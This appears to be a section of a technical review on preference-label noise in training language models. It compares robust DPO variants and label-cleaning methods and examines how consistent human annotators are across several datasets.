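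## Methods that correct for wrong labels, and how they were tested

After people have given their labels, engineers can still limit the harm from wrong ones by changing the training loss, weighting each label by how trustworthy it seems, or deleting suspicious labels. Changing the loss adds no information about what people prefer, while using outside models to find suspicious labels adds information from those models' judgements.

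### Two corrections for a known flip rate

Let g be the reward gap that a policy in training currently gives to a pair, counted in favour of the answer that the label prefers. Plain DPO has the loss L(g) = ln(1 + e^{−g}), and the same pair with its label reversed has the loss L(−g). If a share η of labels is flipped at random, *label smoothing* mixes the two:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\eta)\,L(g) + \eta\,L(-g)$$

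Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reverse loss instead and rescale the result:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\eta)\,L(g) - \eta\,L(-g)}{1-2\eta}$$

Suppose a fifth of the labels are flipped (η = 0.2) and the policy favours the better answer by a gap of 1.5. The loss is then 0.2 for the correct order and 1.7 for the reverse. The robust loss is (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.7)/0.6 = −0.3 for a correct label and (0.8 × 1.7 − 0.2 × 0.2)/0.6 = 2.2 for a flipped one. Its average over all the labels is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.2, which equals the loss without flips. Plain DPO averages 0.5 on the same labels.

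The label-smoothing loss averages 0.68, even further from the clean loss. On labels that already contain flips, smoothing acts like a second round of flips and shrinks the fitted gaps again, though it keeps their order. But it also limits memorisation. With one label per pair and η = 0.2, the fitted gap stops growing at 1.4.

The robust loss is right on average, but it varies more from label to label. Its variance is

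$$\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{(1-2\eta)^2}\,g^2$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 1.0 at η = 0.2, 3.7 at η = 0.4 and 7.5 at η = 0.45. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give the variance before dividing by 1 − 2η, which makes it look bounded, but without that division the average also shrinks towards zero. Their bound on the number of labels contains the factor 1/(1 − 2η)², as it does for a majority vote.

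The robust loss may also lead a large model that can memorise single pairs to follow each wrong label further than plain DPO would. Because L(−g) = L(g) + g, the robust loss simplifies to L(g) − ηg/(1 − 2η), so the correction lowers the loss at a constant rate as the gap widens in the label's direction, even if the label is wrong. This does no harm when many labels on similar pairs offset each other.

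### Estimating which labels are wrong

Both corrections need a value for η, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune by cross-validation. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates η during training, separately for each annotator if the data show who gave each label. It uses *expectation-maximization*, a statistical method that here alternates between guessing which labels are correct and refitting the model to those guesses.

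1. Give every annotator a starting reliability r, such as 0.9. (This is 1 minus the flip rate.)
2. For each label, take the probability p that the current policy gives to the labelled answer being better, and calculate the chance w that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1-r)(1-p)}$$

3. Train the policy with weight w on the recorded order and 1 − w on the reverse.
4. Move each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels, and return to step 2.

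With r = 0.9, a label to which the policy gives a probability p of 20% has a 69% chance, w, of being correct, and one to which it gives 5% has a 32% chance. As long as r is above one half, w is always larger than p, so training still pulls the policy towards the label. In the second case, it pulls the policy from 5% towards 32%, though less strongly than plain DPO would. Cao and colleagues write that a low w turns training towards the opposite answer, but the formula doesn't do this for any r above one half.

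Wang and colleagues propose a loss called UDPO, which looks different but is closely related. Apart from a constant, it is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label, allowing for flips:

$$-\ln\left[(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)\right]$$

RE-PO's steps maximise this probability too, so with r fixed at 1 − η the two methods update the policy equally strongly. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random guessing was an early version of the idea. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased because its average differs from the clean loss. But if η is correct, its minimum is still in the right place, and the location of the minimum determines the fitted policy.

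The table shows how strongly one label widens the reward gap under each loss when η = 0.2. A negative number means the label narrows the gap.

| Current gap in favour of the labelled answer | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | UDPO, or RE-PO with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

UDPO almost ignores labels that the policy strongly contradicts, much as RIME's filter does in simulated robot tasks. Both methods risk circularity because the model being trained helps decide which labels it learns from. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could also trust the wrong labels if its starting model is badly misaligned.

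Wang and colleagues prove that setting η too high does no harm, which would make the method much easier to use, but their proof assumes that the better answer would always win if no labels were flipped. If people prefer an answer only 75% of the time and no labels are flipped, UDPO still ranks the two answers correctly but overstates the preference. With η = 0.2 it fits a preference of 92%, and with η at 0.25 or above the gap between the two answers grows without limit.

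Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) present PACMR-DPO in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. In this method, a small neural network sets the weight of each label. They train the network so that the policy's preference between two answers stays the same after the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. The method therefore doesn't need a flip rate or a set of clean labels.

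### Guarding against a range of label distributions

Engineers can also avoid modelling the errors and prepare for the worst case within a limit. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, do this with a method called DPO-PRO. For each pair, it starts from an estimate q of the share of judgements that favour answer A. It then trains on whichever share p gives the current policy the largest loss, subject to

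$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

where ρ sets the amount of caution. If the policy favours A, the worst share is q − √(ρq(1 − q)). With ρ = 0.1, a share of 80% becomes 67%, while 99% only falls to 96%. If the permitted range includes one half, the safest policy is to be indifferent, so the best reward gap is zero. At ρ = 0.1, this happens for every pair with q between about 35% and 65%.

A single yes-or-no label gives q = 0 or q = 1, so the range has no width and DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO. The method therefore needs repeated judgements or a judge that reports a probability.

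Kim and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and rated answers, using a reward model's preferences as the truth. They mixed each preference with its opposite, giving the opposite a weight of α, which acts as a flip rate. They call α = 0.3 low noise and α = 0.6 high noise. The mixing multiplies each preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2α, which is 0.4 at the low level and −0.2 at the high one. A true preference of 90% therefore becomes 66% at α = 0.3 and 42% at α = 0.6. At the high level, the training data favour the worse answer on every pair that isn't a tie.

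The table shows the share of prompts on which a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's answer to the dataset's chosen answer. Dr.DPO is an earlier method that guards against changes in the whole dataset rather than in the labels alone.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
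| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO did worse than plain DPO at α = 0 and α = 0.3, where the labels still favored the better response, and led only at α = 0.6, where they favored the worse one. At α = 0.6, every q lies between 40% and 60%, so with ρ = 0.1 the ideal outcome of training is to learn nothing. DPO-PRO's small lead there suggests that it followed misleading labels less closely, not that it recovered the true preferences. On the reward model's average score, the two lower settings of ρ beat plain DPO at α = 0, by 924 and 913 to 877, but plain DPO was still ahead at α = 0.3.

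Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a maternal health programme that can phone 210 of 2,100 mothers each week. A language model turned instructions such as "prefer young and elderly beneficiaries" into reward functions, and a planning algorithm used these to choose whom to call. DPO-PRO's calling policies scored 1% to 6% higher than plain DPO's under reward functions that people had written. But every DPO variant scored higher after the researchers added noise at α = 0.3. They suggest that the original language-model labels were already poor, and that the extra noise discouraged overfitting to them. The test therefore can't show how DPO-PRO's advantage depends on the noise level.

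### Results with added random flips

Robust DPO did best in a test that matched its assumptions. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using only pairs whose sentiment scores clearly differed and flipping 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the unbiased loss undid only part of the damage. The score was 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the plain loss and 0.99 for clean labels.

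Wang and colleagues compared more methods on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts, using human labels with and without added flips. These are win rates against the starting model, averaged over two models and both datasets:

| Method | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| Label smoothing | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| Robust DPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
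| Dr.DPO | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| UDPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Label smoothing did not help in either of two studies. Qu and colleagues compared each method directly with plain DPO on 800 prompts per task, and smoothing lost at all three flip rates (20%, 30% and 40%) in both dialogue and summarisation. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also found that it did worse than plain DPO on dialogue data.

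IPO beat plain DPO by 5 to 10 points on average in Wang and colleagues' tests, but did much worse than DPO in Qu and colleagues' tests on the same two kinds of data. A method's rank evidently depends a good deal on the model and the training settings.

PACMR-DPO beat plain DPO in all six of Qu and colleagues' settings. They also checked whether it had identified the flipped labels. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, it gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the weights were 0.52 and 0.50, so it barely distinguished them. Its wins over plain DPO there still exceeded its losses by 24% of all comparisons, about the same as for robust DPO (22%) and Dr.DPO (24%). Most of that advantage must have come from something other than identifying wrong labels, perhaps from smaller updates, since halving every weight also slows memorisation.

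### Results on labels as they were collected

Engineers with real data need to know whether a method helps without artificially added label flips. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the original human labels, UDPO scored almost 10 points higher than plain DPO. The gain was smaller with separate reward models, where their method scored 78.3% and plain training scored 76.0%. The unbiased loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues scored 74.9% in that setting, but it beat plain training by 3 points with 40% added flips.

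Cao and colleagues trained policies on answers to UltraFeedback prompts and scored them with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. With win rates adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama 3 model. Robust DPO reached 28.1% and 37.3%, so on Llama 3 it did worse than plain DPO.

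The 7-point gain on Mistral is probably an overestimate. It came with a starting reliability of 0.9, while starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 each gave a win rate of about 31%, a gain of 2 to 3 points. The comparison of settings also used the same benchmark as the main result.

Cao and colleagues' most realistic test used MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified people. RE-PO estimated each person's reliability and raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3. These are useful gains, but a language model judged the results, not the 227 people.

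### Deleting suspicious labels

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways to clean a dataset before training. Some used GPT-4o to score both answers, some used reward models, and some kept only complex or varied prompts. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets, trained Llama 3 with DPO on each version, and scored each trained model's answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

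The best method was a vote among six public reward models, deleting every pair on which more than half of them disagreed with the label. It had the highest average score on all four datasets. Reversing those labels instead of deleting them was much riskier:

| Dataset | All labels kept | Outvoted labels deleted | Outvoted labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
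| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels were outvoted and found that many had vague prompts, which led to generic or invented answers. Reversing the label doesn't fix these pairs. Some of the outvoted labels were correct.

They also measured how often the cleaned model won or tied against the uncleaned one on 200 prompts. The six-model vote scored between 65% and 77% and came first on only one dataset. Counting ties raises every method's score. For example, two equally good models that tie on 20% of prompts would each score 60%.

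With other training algorithms, deleting outvoted labels raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The gains were less consistent with other language models. With four more models, the reward rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset for Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight for UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

Robust DPO, one of the algorithms tested, had a lower average reward than plain DPO on all four datasets with the original labels, and it stayed lower after cleaning. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' results, which include the same Anthropic data. They searched for the best settings for every method they compared, and robust DPO may need that search because its constant push grows quickly with η.

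Yeh and Li acknowledge that the benchmark can't show how many deleted labels were wrong, because nobody knows the correct labels. Deleting labels that conflict with the scores of six reward models makes the training data agree more with reward models in general. A seventh may then score the policy higher whether or not people would. This is less of a worry for the win-or-tie rates than for the rewards, because Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on 50 prompts and found good agreement.

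### Errors that depend on the item and the person

Robust DPO and UDPO with a single η assume that every label has the same chance of a flip. If errors cluster on one kind of pair, the correction can make them worse. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong overall, but 70% are wrong when a long, mistaken answer meets a short, correct one. Plain DPO learns to prefer the long answer by a gap of 0.85. A correction with η = 0.3 recovers the "true" share of votes for the short answer as

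$$\frac{0.3-\eta}{1-2\eta} = \frac{0.3-0.3}{0.4} = 0$$

and concludes that people always prefer the long one. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to flip rates that differ between pairs, but only for rates below one half, which excludes this case.

Estimating a separate reliability for each annotator helps when some are careless, but it can also treat a minority taste as carelessness. If 30 of 100 annotators honestly prefer brief answers, RE-PO will tend to give them a low reliability once the policy has learned the majority's taste. PACMR-DPO's translation test wouldn't catch a shared bias either, because a policy that favours long answers will favour them just as consistently after translation.

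The results on original labels are therefore better evidence than those on labels with added flips. They suggest that RE-PO, UDPO and deletion by vote often help with real data, typically by a few points. They don't show that the methods helped by finding errors, since weaker updates or a shift towards the judge's preferences could produce the same gains.

### Asking again

A simple alternative is to buy more labels for the same pairs. Suppose 20% of labels are random flips. An engineer can ask a second person about each pair, and a third if the first two disagree. This takes 2.3 labels per pair on average and cuts the share of wrong results from 20% to 10%. Spending the same money on labels for new pairs would provide about a third more information than relabelling, measured as (1 − 2η)² per label, where η is the share of wrong labels. This assumes that new pairs are free and that training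 makes full use of them. With a large model that memorises individual errors, reducing wrong labels may help more than this calculation suggests.

Labelling a small sample twice is worthwhile in any case, because it gives an estimate of the flip rate that robust DPO needs. Two independent labels with flip rate η disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 32% at η = 0.2. Relabelling 500 pairs would estimate η to within about 3.5 percentage points. Close pairs push the estimate up, because people can disagree about them without making a mistake.

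On close pairs, a few extra labels rarely settle which answer is better. If each label is right 55% of the time, a majority of three is right 57.5% of the time, and a mistake loses little utility anyway. The extra labels are useful because they reveal that the pair is close. A six-to-four split can be used in training to keep the reward gap small, whereas a single label on a close pair looks the same as one on a clear pair. Kim and colleagues collected such splits by asking a language-model judge ten times about each pair in the health programme, though ten answers from one judge all share its biases.

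Second labels are probably most valuable for pairs where the policy's preference strongly conflicts with the first label. RE-PO's w already identifies these pairs, and an engineer could send them back to people for relabeling instead of using the policy to override the original labels. That would break the circularity, because the new evidence would come from outside the model.

Asking several people to label the same pair also fails on the long, mistaken answer, as the corrections do. If 70% of people choose that answer, a majority of three people will choose it 78% of the time, so the engineer would have to ask someone who has checked the facts instead.

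## Measurements of how consistent human judges are

For many preference datasets, researchers publish how often two people disagree when they label the same pairs. This disagreement rate is the closest thing to a direct measurement of noise in real labels, but estimating an error rate from it requires an assumption about why people disagree.

### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose two passengers watch the same two drives, and each names the worse drive with probability ε, independently of the other. Like two labels with independent flips, their answers differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so their agreement a is 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). Solving for the error gives

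$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 73% between two passengers is consistent with each misjudging about 16% of pairs. The disagreement rate is higher, at 27%, because an error by either passenger can cause a disagreement.

The equation has a second solution, an error rate of 84%. If a misleading camera angle makes each passenger pick the worse drive 84% of the time, two passengers will also agree 73% of the time. The same agreement rate can occur when nobody makes a mistake. If 84 of 100 passengers prefer the steady style and 16 prefer the brisk one, two passengers picked at random will agree 73% of the time.

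Another complication is that the formula can underestimate the average error rate when some pairs are harder to judge than others. If every judge gets half the pairs right and guesses at random on the other half, two judges agree 75% of the time. The formula then gives an error rate of 15%, but the real average is 25%. When judges' errors are independent and their error rates are below one half, the formula gives the lowest average error rate that fits the agreement. The errors it leaves out fall on close pairs, where choosing the worse option loses little utility.

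Asking the same passenger twice helps to separate error from taste. The 16 who like brisk driving will say so both times, whereas a passenger with a 16% chance of error on each answer will give the same answer twice only 73% of the time. The second question has to come late enough that the passenger doesn't remember the first answer. Asking twice still won't reveal an error that the passenger makes every time, such as always being misled by the camera angle.

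Many researchers also correct agreement for chance. *Cohen's kappa* does this for two judges:

$$\kappa = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

where c is the agreement expected if both judges kept their overall shares of each answer but gave the answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more judges, and *Krippendorff's alpha* also handles graded scales. If judges choose each of two options half the time, c is one half and kappa equals 2a − 1, which under independent errors is (1 − 2ε)². This is the same factor by which random flips reduce the value of a label, so a kappa of 0.43 would mean that each label is worth 43% of a correct one.

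Kappa is misleading when nearly all answers are the same. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of situations and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance, c, was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. On another question, where their answers were split about evenly, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985.

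### Agreement in recent preference data

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was higher for law (0.50) and science (0.48) than for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35), where experts are more likely to differ in taste.

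In *PanicToCalm* (2025), three experts also compared 50 pairs of replies to people having panic attacks. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.42 on Gwet's coefficient, which is less sensitive than kappa to one answer being much more common than the other. The 95% interval is wide because there were so few pairs. It runs from 0.21 to 0.62, which corresponds to error rates between 27% and 11% per comparison.

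In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students labeled 720 items from Anthropic's dialogue data, with two students per item. Students could prefer either answer or neither. The two students gave the same response on 59% of items and opposite preferences on 19%, and only one of them had a preference on the other 22%. Since students chose neither answer 20% of the time overall, both students in a pair must have done so on about 9% of items. When both had a preference, they therefore agreed about 72% of the time.

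*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites some older figures, which are useful mainly as history. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula for independent errors.

| Task | Judges | Agreement | Chance-corrected | Implied pair error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, 2026 | Three experts per pair | 71% | 0.43 | 17% |
| Replies about panic attacks, 2025 | Three experts per pair | | 0.42 | 18% |
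| Chatbot dialogue, 2025 | Two students per item | 72% when both chose | 0.40 with ties | 16% |
| Older: text summaries, 2020 | | 73–77% | | 13–16% |
| Older: chatbot dialogue, 2022 | | 63% | | 25% |
| Older: music, 2024 | | 60% | | 28% |

These error rates are calculated rather than measured. They would be too high where people disagree because their tastes differ, and too low where judges share a bias.

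A model can match an expert's labels more often than two experts match each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* nevertheless treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. If the experts' errors are independent, a model that always picks the better report will match a single expert's label 83% of the time, because only the label can be wrong. If the experts differ in taste instead, a model that predicts the more popular choice will still match a random expert at least as often as another expert does. The trained model's 65.7% accuracy therefore leaves more room for improvement than the comparison with 71.4% suggests.

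Preferences estimated from many pooled labels are much more stable than single labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing adverts in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split their labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the answers marked the adverts as adverts and 0.966 when they didn't. Random errors had evidently averaged out, but a bias shared by most people would appear in both halves and so would not lower the reliability.

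### Changing the format or the medium

Dsouza and Kovatchev wanted to know whether people judge more reliably when they compare two answers than when they rate each answer separately. At a different time, the same students gave every answer a rating from 1 to 5, and the higher rating counted as a preference. Here are the results for the two formats:

| Format | Same response | Opposite preferences | Weighted kappa |
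|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Direct choice | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that direct choice gives better data, since it produced more identical responses but also more opposite ones. Ji and colleagues favor comparisons on the grounds that comparing produces milder errors. This result doesn't support that claim, but it can't rule it out either, because agreement rates don't detect a bias that judges share, and such a bias could be stronger in one format than in the other.

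When Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's choices with the same student's ratings, the preferences matched on 60% of items and were opposite on 12%. The kappa was 0.50, higher than the kappa between two students using the same format. They describe agreement across formats as weaker than agreement between students, but that holds only after they remove the most disputed items.

The disputed items mostly differed between the two formats. The two sets overlapped by 25%, compared with about 11% if they had been unrelated. An engineer who removes "ambiguous" pairs based on one format may therefore remove pairs that people could judge well in the other.

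Broukhim and colleagues tested whether people who hear an answer prefer the same one as people who read it. They took 100 prompts with two answers each from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. One group read the answers, and another heard the same words in synthetic speech. Excluding people who failed an attention check left 94 raters. For each of 20 prompts, a rater scored both answers from 1 to 100, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

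They measured reliability by the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than from the raters or from chance. For one rater it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in speech, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If R is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

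With about nine raters, this gives the values that Broukhim and colleagues report, 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech. Three or four raters are enough to reach about 0.5, which Broukhim and colleagues call moderate.

Yet the average ratings of readers and listeners, each from about nine people, favored the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because the reliability figures describe variation among all 200 answers, while a winner depends on the difference between two answers to one prompt, which is often small. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only prompts with a clear winner. Measuring how often two separate groups of readers pick the same winner would be a useful control.

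However, noise can't easily explain all of the disagreement between readers and listeners. On the 40 prompts that make sense only with the previous turn, the two groups picked different winners 68% of the time, more than the 50% expected from guessing. On the other 60 prompts, they differed 35% of the time. Answer length influenced readers more than listeners, and both groups rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. Using readers' labels may therefore lead to the wrong policy for a voice assistant, even when many readers agree.

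Broukhim and colleagues also recorded how long people took to answer. People became faster with practice while their ratings stayed stable, so speed can change without any change in certainty, and speed alone doesn't justify giving quick answers more weight. In a follow-up test where the earlier conversation was also spoken, reliability fell almost to zero because some raters barely distinguished between answers. When the faster half of raters was removed, the typical rating gap by which an answer won returned to normal, so some quick answers evidently came from careless raters rather than confident ones.

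### Asking the same person again

Asking someone the same question again is most useful when only that person can say which option is better. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored facts about them. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

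When the judges repeated a comparison, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so in 74% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few comparisons it isn't statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

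If every change had been a reversal, 68% self-agreement would fit a pair error of 20%. But people could also call the answers about the same, and a move from a preference to a tie counted as a change, so the true error rate is probably lower. Differences in values between people can't explain the changes, because each person was compared only with themselves.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined repeats with other checks. Annotators judged how similar two answers were, rather than which was better. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, to test both memory for the first judgement and sensitivity to position. Other pairs contained two identical answers, to catch annotators who weren't reading. Annotators were stable on the repeats, but agreed with each other much less about meaning (an alpha of 0.33) than about form (0.61).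 People can evidently apply their own reading of a question consistently while disagreeing with each other about what it means.

### Answers without a settled preference

So far, an inconsistent answer has counted as a failed attempt to report a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that there is often no settled preference to report. They distinguish three kinds of unreliable answer:

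- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but gives one because the task requires it. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people's answers to the same political questions, months apart, were only weakly related.
- A *constructed preference* is one that a person puts together while answering, from whatever seems relevant at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues take this idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic.
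- A *measurement artefact* comes from the task itself, such as a misunderstood scale or an answer that the annotator didn't read.

People can also read the same question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each annotator the same question again won't reveal this difference, because each of them answers consistently.

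Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of ratings, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). For *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues treat disagreement as information about people's values instead of noise. Traits such as education and experience of online abuse predicted ratings, but explained only about 2% of their variation, or 7% with combinations of traits. Some of the disagreement is therefore systematic, but the rest could be taste or error.

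Few preference datasets contain deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model's numerical representations of prompts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

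These counts include many reasonable differences. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers, so in the others people may have liked one answer more. In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings came from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt was clearly more harmful in four of these seven. Their breakdown shows that in about 106 of the 240 cases, or nearly half, people rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as they should have.

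In PRISM, researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a real but unsettled view. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to an answer that just repeated the prompt.

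Since the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't show how common each kind is among all answers. They also classified the cases partly by subject matter, so it isn't surprising that all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes.

In PluriHarms, three of the seven pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and people's ratings of the two wordings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. For two questions about finding security flaws in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the differences went in both directions, so the averages were almost equal (48 and 49). For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording moved people mostly in one direction, and adding raters would not remove that shift.

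### The effect of removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' most prominent claim is that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap in mean rating between the more and less consistent halves of annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

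For the majority judgements, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. The researchers don't report how many judgements would change if they drew only from a random half.

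A more serious problem is that PluriHarms' measure of consistency can make careful judges look inconsistent. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected in random groups of prompts that the person had rated, and counts a low ratio as consistent. But PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them can have a high ratio.

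Strict raters also get low ratios because the scale stops at 100. Suppose two people rate five prompts on one theme, from mild to severe, and five harmless prompts that both rate 0. The lenient person rates the first five 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the strict person rates them 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Their ratios are 0.45 and 0.03, although neither has contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people with low ratios rated prompts as more harmful (a correlation of −0.65) and concluded that inconsistent people tend to be more permissive. At least part of that correlation could come from the ceiling of the scale, in which case removing annotators with high ratios would mostly remove lenient ones.

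### Reading unstable answers as weak preferences

Unstable answers can still be useful for choosing a policy. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts can be read as weakly preferring it, and a Bradley-Terry fit with β = 1 represents this as a utility gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for constructed preferences, as long as the variation comes from legitimate considerations whose importance changes between occasions. They reject it for non-attitudes and for answers that depend on wording or presentation order.

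If someone has no opinion about two greetings and picks each half the time, the fitted gap between their scores is zero, which is correct. Such labels waste money but don't favour a worse policy on average. If the person usually picks the greeting shown second, however, the fit can show a preference that comes only from the order in which the greetings were shown.

Differences between repeated ratings also exaggerate how inconsistent a person's comparisons are. Someone who uses the scale more generously on Tuesday than on Monday may rate an answer 20 points higher on Tuesday but still prefer the same one of two answers on both days.

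Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and giving each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeats. This adds little work, but it only identifies very unreliable people. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true self-agreement is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. The researchers also couldn't predict who would be inconsistent from age, politics or psychological traits. In PluriHarms, their measure varied more between themes than between people, so the same number of repeats might be more useful for finding topics that people can't judge reliably.

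### Estimated noise ratios in public datasets

Most public datasets have no repeated labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates label noise with Cleanlab, a program that searches for wrong labels. Cleanlab takes a classifier's predictions on examples the classifier wasn't trained on, and flags a label when the classifier predicts a different one with enough confidence. The "noise ratio" is the share of labels that Cleanlab flags.

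The last column of this table shows how often two judges would agree if each had that error rate and their errors were independent:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise ratio | Agreement this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% | 97% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% | 93% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% | 89% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | People | 38.97% | 52% |
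| SHP | People | 47.77% | 50% |

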